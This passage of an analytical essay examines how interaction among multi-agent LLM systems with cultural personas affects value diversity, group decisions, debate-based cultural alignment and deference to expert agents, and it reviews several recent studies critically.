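Okawa also mixed agents with different temperatures. In the investment task, the average share of American assets fell from 91.8% to 89.8%. In a task where agents judged models' answers, their bias towards their own model's answers fell by a similar amount. Neither fall is clearly larger than its margin of error (own calculation). Raising the temperature for all agents had a much larger effect, but in a cultural group that would add random disagreement rather than disagreement between cultures.

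The agents in these debates had no cultures to represent. In Okawa's equations, partial agreement can last when agents have strong and opposing biases, which fits the small loss of diversity in the survey experiment. Lock-in seems more likely on questions where a country's name barely changes a model's answer, such as those on which models could not distinguish Algeria from Saudi Arabia. Conformity that grows as peers agree could also explain why many of the survey groups kept losing diversity after the first round. The averaging model can't explain this, because with a β of 0.034 it predicts almost all of the loss in the first round.

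### Who sees whom, how often and when

A designer can choose which agents see one another's answers. The table shows the averaging model's results for five agents that start equally far apart, with a β of 0.5 (own calculation). In the circle layout, each agent sees only one other agent's answers. In the hub layout, four agents see only the fifth agent's answers, and the fifth sees all of theirs.

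| Layout | Diversity kept after one round | Diversity kept once settled | Largest weight of one culture in the group's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone sees everyone | 38% | 44% | 20% |
| Circle | 60% | 44% | 20% |
| Hub | 42% | 46% | 40% |

Arranging the agents in a circle delays the loss of diversity but does not prevent it. Stopping after one round therefore helps in a circle, where it keeps 60% of the diversity, but not when every agent sees every other, because diversity is already at its lowest after the first round. The hub layout keeps slightly more diversity than the others, but it doubles the weight of the hub's culture and leaves the other four with 15% each. A group with a Brazilian coordinator would drift towards Brazilian answers even if all five agents were equally easily influenced.

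The spin model gives a stronger reason to limit contact. In it, conformity grows with the number of other agents each agent sees, so a sparse network can keep a group below the threshold for lock-in. In Okawa's experiments, groups did form weaker norms when their agents saw fewer of the others.

Liu and colleagues tested six network layouts by disturbing one agent and measuring how far the agents at the end of the network moved, divided by how far the disturbed agent moved. The averages ranged from 0.11 in a tree to 0.21 in a mesh, but the networks also differed in size, from 4 to 11 agents, so these averages can't be used to rank the layouts. Within a layout, the effect was larger when the disturbed agent was central or could reach more of the final agents, and smaller when it read answers from many other agents, which diluted the disturbance.

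The most affected final agent moved about 2.4 times as far as the average one, so the agent for one country can change a lot even when the average change in its cultural group is small. A formula based only on β and the shape of the network explained just 12% of the variation in these effects, so calculations like those in the table are a rough guide.

The order in which agents contribute matters too. In another test, three agents planned, drafted and revised an essay, and only the planner was instructed to hold a particular value. An AI judge rated the final text's support for that value at 6.9 to 7.0 out of 7, compared with 3.0 to 4.0 when the planner had no such instruction. The later agents' job was to develop the planner's text, so they had little reason to change the value it supported. A Nigerian agent that revises a Brazilian agent's proposal will probably contribute less of its own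 view than if it had written the first proposal.

Recording every agent's answers before contact takes little effort and preserves the views that contact may change. It also makes it possible to measure any loss of diversity, which is how Xu and colleagues found the loss they reported. Asking the agents again at the end, without showing them the other answers, would show whether the change lasts. An agent without a memory should return to its initial answers, apart from random variation, because its instructions haven't changed, but an agent that stores its conversations may not.

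Designers can also build the tie to the initial answer into the software. *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) represents each agent's belief as a number, which a formula updates and pulls back towards its starting value with a strength that the designer sets. The researchers could recover this strength from beliefs that had been put into words, although all four models they tested distorted the beliefs in the process. The GPT models, for example, exaggerated positions on both sides, while Claude exaggerated mainly the negative ones. These distortions affected the results much less when the agents were strongly tied to their starting beliefs.

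## What value diversity changes in group decisions

Contact that makes agents more alike matters only if a group does its job worse when its members agree. Designers who want diverse values usually hope to represent people fairly, consider more options, or avoid errors that all the agents would share, but there is a serious objection to each of these hopes.

### Reasons for diversity, and objections

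Suppose a company asks a group of agents to advise on rules for a website with users in Nigeria, Brazil and China. If all the agents express one outlook, none of them argues for what most of the users want. A group with more diverse values at least puts those users' positions forward.

However, nobody in Nigeria chose the Nigerian agent or told it what to defend, and nobody there can dismiss it. Elected representatives get their authority from such procedures, not from holding typical opinions. Even an agent that matched Nigerian survey answers perfectly, without stereotypes, would only forecast what Nigerians think, and the company could still use it as an excuse not to ask them. This objection is strongest when the agents' votes settle something that affects people, and has little force when the agents are used for simulations or to prepare for a real consultation.

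Value diversity can widen a group's search because people with different priorities notice different options. An agent that values tradition might propose restoring a temple, which an agent concerned with economic growth might not suggest. But the group then has to compare the proposals and settle disagreements, and the number of pairs that could disagree rises from 10 with five agents to 171 with 19. The added options have to be worth the extra discussion, which may end in a stalemate or a compromise that no member wanted.

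Diversity can also stop a shared error from deciding the outcome. If five agents each judge correctly 70% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right about 84% of the time. If they always make the same errors, the vote is right only 70% of the time, the same as a single agent (own calculation).

This calculation assumes that there is a right answer, but many questions about values don't have one. It also doesn't justify including every value. If one agent would permit torture and another would forbid it, permitting a little torture is not a sensible compromise, and the first agent does not improve the group by making the group's errors more varied. Designers therefore have to decide which values are negotiable before they try to maximise diversity. That decision depends on values too, much as the limits of Overton pluralism depend on what counts as a reasonable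 answer.

### Diverse methods and diverse values

The best-known formal argument for diversity is Lu Hong and Scott Page's 2004 proof that, under certain conditions, a randomly chosen group of problem solvers outperforms a group of the individually best ones. The solvers take turns, each improving the current solution as far as it can before passing it on. The best solvers tend to use similar methods and get stuck at the same point, while a random group probably includes someone who can find a further improvement.

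The mathematician Abigail Thompson objected in 2014 that the conditions of Hong and Page's theorem nearly contain its conclusion. One condition is that every solution short of the best can be improved by at least one solver, so a group with every type of solver cannot get stuck. The group of the best solvers consists of near copies of a single solver that sometimes does get stuck. Thompson also argued that Hong and Page's computer simulation shows the benefits of randomness in a search rather than of diversity. Diverse groups may still do better in practice, but the theorem is weak evidence that they do.

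Even without these problems, the theorem would not apply directly to values, because it assumes that all the solvers agree on which of two solutions is better and differ only in how they search. Suppose instead that one agent would rather fund a clinic and another a temple. The first moves the money to the clinic, the second moves it back, and the process never ends, although each agent considers its own change an improvement.

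Different values may still lead agents to search for solutions in different ways. Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) cite Hong and Page in *On the Dynamics of Multi-Agent LLM Communities Driven by Value Diversity* and suggest that diverse values could give a group a broader set of approaches. To test this, researchers would have to measure both how the agents search and what they value.

### Votes on a public budget

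Xu and colleagues examined whether groups with more diverse survey answers also have broader priorities for public spending. They compared the least and most diverse groups of five cultures using Claude Opus 4.7. They gave each agent a list of 13 projects, which GPT-5.5 had written by turning each theme of the World Values Survey into a public programme. The list included a religious heritage festival, a security camera network, a green energy programme and language support for immigrants.

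Each agent chose exactly four projects without seeing the other agents' choices, and did so 20 times, so each group of five agents produced 400 approvals. The less diverse group gave most of its approvals to a few projects, while the more diverse group spread them much more widely. The researchers found the same pattern when they repeated the experiment on GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

The two groups also represent different cultures, so their votes may differ for reasons other than diversity. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this and call the results descriptive, but they still conclude that homogenisation "directly narrows collective decision-making", which is a causal claim. A narrow vote, like a low diversity score, may accurately reflect the people the agents represent, and comparing it with votes from people in the same countries would show whether it does. Part of the link between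 the votes and the survey also comes from the study's design, because the projects were based on the survey's themes.

Inconsistent agents can look diverse here too, because random choices would give each project about 31 approvals, the widest spread possible. Comparing ballots across the 20 repetitions can check for this. Two random ballots share about 1.2 projects on average (own calculation). If ballots from the same agent usually share three or four projects and ballots from different agents share only one or two, the agents have stable and different priorities.

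The experiment ends with the vote totals, before any project wins funding. The rule for choosing the winners could keep much of the diversity in the votes from reaching the outcome. Suppose three agents approve projects 1 to 4, two agents approve projects 5 to 8, all projects cost the same, and the budget covers four. If the projects with the most approvals win, the first three agents get everything they voted for and the other two get nothing. A proportional rule, which gives each part of a group influence over a matching share of the budget, would fund at least one project that the two agents support.

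### Rules for a community of agents

Huang and colleagues gave agents the more open task of writing rules for their own community. To give the agents values, the researchers had a model write stories about people facing ethical dilemmas from a set of 84, then reflect on which values each story expressed. Some agents had one of Schwartz's ten basic values, and others had two neighbouring ones, such as benevolence and universalism. The communities had 4, 10 or 30 agents, with diverse values, similar values or no assigned values. All agents ran on Llama 3.1 70B.

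The agents first held private conversations over 25 rounds, choosing their own partners. Each agent then proposed two rules, and the group briefly discussed them. The researchers classified each rule by the political philosopher whose ideas it most resembled. Rousseauian rules emphasise consensus and inclusion, Lockean rules emphasise individual rights and fair procedures, and Hobbesian rules emphasise order and hierarchy.

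Among agents without assigned values, nearly 90% of the rules were Rousseauian. Among agents with assigned values, 80.3% were Rousseauian and 15.7% Lockean. The chance that two randomly chosen rules are of different types rises from about 18% to 33% (own calculation). The assigned values influenced the proposals, and agents that valued power or security were more likely to favour Hobbesian rules. But four in five rules still reflected the preference for consensus that the model shows without instructions.

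The size of the change is also uncertain, because Huang and colleagues do not say how many rules the percentages are based on. If each condition had 60 rules, the number that one community of 30 agents produces, a difference this large would occur by chance about one time in seven (own calculation). The comparison is also between agents with values and agents without them, so it does not isolate the effect of diversity. Comparing communities with diverse values to communities with similar values would isolate it. Huang and colleagues report that the diverse communities did better on a combined measure of conversational depth, rule quality and safety, but they do not give the scores.

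The results do not show the instability that the abstract attributes to extreme heterogeneity. The combined measure was lowest in communities without assigned values, higher in those with similar values, and highest in those with diverse values. It also rose with the number of agents, though less between 10 and 30 agents than between 4 and 10. Those smaller gains are diminishing returns, whereas instability would mean that performance fell or that the agents' values kept changing. The researchers surveyed the agents' values every five rounds, which could have revealed such changes, but the results do not include those surveys. They would also be needed to check the abstract's claim that diversity makes values more stable.

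The conversation patterns are the closest the results come to evidence that diversity makes coordination harder. Agents with a single value mostly talked to others with similar values, and few conversations connected these clusters. Agents with two values formed more links between clusters. A designer who wants a diverse group to exchange ideas may therefore need to choose who talks to whom. The experiment ended before the agents had to adopt a common set of rules, so it does not show whether diverse communities find it harder to agree.

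### When one value matters more than the mix

Some values may affect a group's success regardless of how diverse its other values are. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Human Values Matter*, tested this in CIVA, a simulated community of 25 GPT-4o agents. Each agent needs about one unit of resources a day and drops out of the simulation if it runs out. To earn resources, every agent chooses one of three factories to work in each day, and the workers in a factory share its output equally. Agents can also exchange messages, give resources away or attack one another.

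A factory with capacity C and n workers produces

output = C / (1 + e^(−0.3(n − 6)))

so output rises as workers join but never quite reaches capacity. The three capacities add up to 25 units, which means that the original factories cannot fully supply 25 agents. Each agent starts with a reserve of 7 to 9 units, after which the community has to deal with a shortage.

The researchers used instructions to strengthen or weaken one of Schwartz's values at a time. They measured success as the average population over the whole simulation, divided by the initial population. When they weakened benevolence or security in every agent, the population quickly collapsed. Strengthening power or stimulation kept the population low, and changing conformity made little difference.

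They then varied the share of agents that received an instruction. The outcome changed abruptly at about a quarter of the agents when the instruction weakened benevolence, and at about three quarters when it strengthened power. The researchers also estimated how far the population could fall from its stable level before it would tend to collapse rather than recover. This margin was 19.0 agents without any instructions, but only 5.4 with weaker benevolence.

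CIVA varies how common a value is, which is different from varying diversity. Success tended to rise as more agents were instructed to emphasise benevolence. If the mix itself mattered, success should have peaked or dipped when half the agents had the instruction, because those communities are the most mixed. The results therefore support the objection that designers should not weaken some values for the sake of variety.

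It is less clear how far this applies elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues designed CIVA to test agents under scarcity, where cooperation is especially important, and they caution that richer or better regulated communities may behave differently. Tests with Mistral models gave similar patterns, but the thresholds depend on the model.

The results for tradition also show that success depends on what one measures. Weakening tradition made the community larger and more resilient to collapse. Strengthening it made the agents more cooperative and raised equality of resources from about 0.5 to 0.7, on a scale where 1 is complete equality. People who value equality most would therefore disagree with people who value population size most about which community did better.

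### Many agents and one answer

Several systems use more than one agent to produce a single answer about culture. In *Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment*, Ki, Rudinger and colleagues (2025) had pairs of small models judge whether people in short stories from 75 countries followed the etiquette of their country. The models received the relevant social rule with each story and could answer yes, no or neither. Each model answered, commented on the other's answer and then answered again. If they still disagreed, a larger model, Gemma 2 27B, decided.

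| Method | Average accuracy | Average parity |
|---|---|---|
| Small models alone | about 67% | 0.960 |
| Debate, with the larger model as judge | 76.3% | 0.972 |
| Larger model alone | 79.2% | 0.964 |

Parity is a cultural group's accuracy divided by the accuracy for English-speaking countries, so 1 means equal accuracy. Debate raised the small models' accuracy and made it slightly more even across cultures. But only two of the 21 pairs were more accurate than the larger model was without debate. Supplying the social rule raised parity more than debate did, from 0.905 to 0.960 for the small models.

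Higher parity does not necessarily benefit the groups with the lowest accuracy. The lowest group accuracy was roughly 75% for debate and 76% for the larger model alone, estimated by assuming groups of equal size (own calculation). On average, debate made the results more even partly because it was less accurate than the larger model for English-speaking countries. The best of many pairs, Gemma 2 and Aya 23, reached 79.7% accuracy and a parity of 0.994, but some of its advantage may be luck because so many combinations were tried.

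In this study, the agents resolved their disagreements in reaching an answer. Both models were right in 29.5% of cases before the debate and 63.7% after it. Little of value was lost, because the models had no assigned cultures and their disagreements were mostly errors about a rule they had been given. The answers also still vary by country, so a story set in Japan can get a different answer from a similar one set in Brazil.

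The loss is more serious when agents with different cultural identities answer a question that has no single right answer. *Mitigating Cultural Bias in LLMs via Multi-Agent Cultural Debate* (Tan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used five agents with detailed personas, such as an urban planner in Amsterdam and a caterer in Amman. The agents answered questions about food, festivals, etiquette, daily habits and customs. In a second round, they read one another's answers and followed a strategy called "Seeking Common Ground while Reserving Differences". Another model then merged the five answers into one.

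Despite its name, the strategy tells the agents to align with what their answers share and to turn culture-specific details into general principles. Asked what to cook for a celebration, the agents might replace five different dishes with the advice to share a meal with family. Some differences do survive, since the merged answer in one of Tan and colleagues' examples mentions mansaf, a Jordanian dish, and ugali, an East African one.

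The main measure is the share of answers that judges consider free of cultural bias. It cannot distinguish answers that cover many cultures from answers that avoid cultural detail, because both can qualify. With GPT-4o and questions in English, the share rose from 47.6% for direct answers to 57.6% for the debate, averaged over eight AI judges. Different judges' ratings of the same answers ranged from 11% to 99%. Four judges rated the debate answers clearly higher than the direct answers, three rated them almost the same, and DeepSeek-R1 rated the debate answers as more biased.

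Tan and colleagues therefore also had a panel of judges with cultural personas vote on each answer. The share of answers judged unbiased rose from 69% to 86%, although ties that included "no bias" counted as unbiased. A more direct test of what the debate preserves would be to count the cultures each answer mentions and check whether people from those cultures recognise the descriptions.

In a separate test with one judge, the share of answers without bias rose from 53% after one round of discussion to 80% after two, then fell to 64% after three. Tan and colleagues suggest that the third round removed cultural nuances. This explanation is doubtful, because answers with fewer cultural details should look less tied to one culture. They also ran each condition only once, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

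Mushtaq, Taj and colleagues (2026), in *WorldView-Bench*, measured how many perspectives an answer contains. Their test has 175 open questions, and software estimates how strongly each response reflects different cultural perspectives. If perspective i has a share p_i and there are n perspectives, the score is

normalised entropy = −Σ p_i log(p_i) / log(n)

The score is 0% if one perspective makes up the whole answer and 100% if all perspectives have equal shares. With four perspectives, shares of 97, 1, 1 and 1% give a score of about 12%, while shares of 42, 25, 19 and 14% give about 94% (own example).

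GPT-4o scored 13% without special instructions and 26% when a system prompt asked for several perspectives. A system in which agents represented different cultures and wrote an answer together scored 94%. Diversity is clearly still present in this system's output, in that one answer covers several outlooks. The design almost guarantees this, because it assigns the perspectives to the agents and then combines what they write.

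An answer can score highly even if its perspectives are inaccurate or it doesn't explain where they conflict. Mushtaq and colleagues also report that sentiment became more positive, reaching 67.7%. An answer that presents every culture favourably can be inclusive yet omit the disagreements that matter for a decision. Equal shares may also be misleading on a question where most cultures agree.

### Compromise and expertise

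These systems rely on the assumption that a group can combine what its members know. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El et al., 2026) tested this on tasks with right answers. In one, four agents ranked 15 items by their usefulness to astronauts stranded on the Moon. One agent had information from NASA's ranking. After four rounds of discussion, the team's error was 79% higher than the expert's alone. When the researchers told the team which member was the expert, its error was still 82% higher, so identifying the expert was not the main difficulty.

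In the transcripts, the agents seem to compromise too readily. In one discussion, the expert explained why a heating unit should stay low in the ranking, and another agent proposed moving it to eighth place as a compromise. Such compromises correlated with larger errors (0.55 on the Moon task), while deferring to the expert correlated with smaller ones (−0.44). Errors also grew as teams expanded from two to eight agents. These tasks used Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, so newer models may defer to experts more readily.

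Pappu and colleagues also gave five standard tests to teams of different models, some of them stronger. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on 100 problems from each test.

| Test | Best single model | Team | Team told who is likely to know | At least one member correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro (academic subjects) | 86.5 | 86 | 86 | 91.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 78 | 76 | 83 | 88.8 |
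| SimpleQA (short facts) | 52 | 51 | 60 | 62.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 29 | 28 | 36 | 47.5 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 73.5 | 63 | 75 | 79.0 |

Teams that knew who the expert was fell short of their best member by 3.7 to 24.2% (own calculation). The paper's headline puts this shortfall at 6.3 to 41.1%, but that range comes from teams that did not know who the expert was. The headline result is also weaker than it sounds because "best member" here means whichever model is right on each problem (the last column of the table).

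Teams without the hint were about as accurate as the best single model on four tests and clearly worse only in mathematics. Similarly, the debating models in Ki and colleagues' study rarely beat the larger model on its own. Teams with the hint did better than the best single model on four tests, but the hint gave them information that model did not have. The evidence that discussion wastes knowledge is therefore strongest in the ranking tasks.

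Compromise also seemed to protect teams from sabotage. When Pappu and colleagues gave one agent the worst possible ranking and told it to sabotage the team, performance hardly fell. They suggest that discussion dilutes a bad contribution just as it dilutes an expert one.

In a cultural group with one agent per country, the Nigerian agent may be the only one with instructions relevant to a question about Nigeria, which makes it the expert. But the other four agents see only that its answer differs from theirs, as a saboteur's would. Settling on the middle position protects the group from one bad agent, but it also loses what one well-informed agent could have contributed.

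The comparison is limited because the Moon task has a correct ranking, while most value questions have no correct answer. If agents for Brazil and China disagree about how much to spend on security, neither is the expert whose answer the other should adopt. A compromise may then be a fair outcome rather than a mistake, depending on what the group is for.

### When to keep a disagreement

If a company wants to know how people in five countries would react to a new policy, the system should report each agent's answer separately, because merging the answers would hide how the countries differ. Where the system has several agents per country, it should also report how opinion divides within each one. The same applies to simulated publics and to any group meant to warn people about objections they have not considered.

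Disagreements about facts should be handled differently from disagreements about values. If five agents give different dates for a Kenyan holiday, their answers are not five legitimate perspectives. The system should settle the question with evidence or by giving more weight to the best-informed agent. Pappu and colleagues' results suggest that telling agents who the expert is may not be enough, so designers may need to build that weight into the procedure.

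Agents do not need to resolve a disagreement when different people can have different outcomes. For instance, an assistant can follow different etiquette in Japan and Brazil, and a website can let each community set some of its own rules. Forcing the agents to agree in these cases would create a conflict that the users do not have.

When a group needs one decision, such as a single budget or a common safety rule, an explicit voting rule is better than discussion until everyone agrees, because agreement may come from agents drifting towards one culture's position, as the Thai agents did when they debated American ones. The system can collect proposals before the agents see one another's answers, have them discuss the proposals, and then count the votes by a rule chosen in advance. Publishing the losing positions along with the result lets people see what was given up and makes the decision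 easier to reopen.

When a decision affects real people, those accountable for the outcome should set the limits and make the final choice. They can exclude options that violate basic rights before the agents begin, so that the agents never bargain over them. They can also ask the people affected whether the agents have described their views correctly. This partly answers the objection about authorisation, because the agents supply arguments and forecasts while people keep the power to decide.

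Many decisions combine facts and values, and it helps to separate them. When discussing the retirement age, the agents should try to agree on how many people will be working in 2050 and what pensions will cost. They may still disagree about whether older people have a duty to keep working or whether families should support them. If the agents report only a single recommended age, a reader cannot tell whether they agreed about the forecast, the values or neither.
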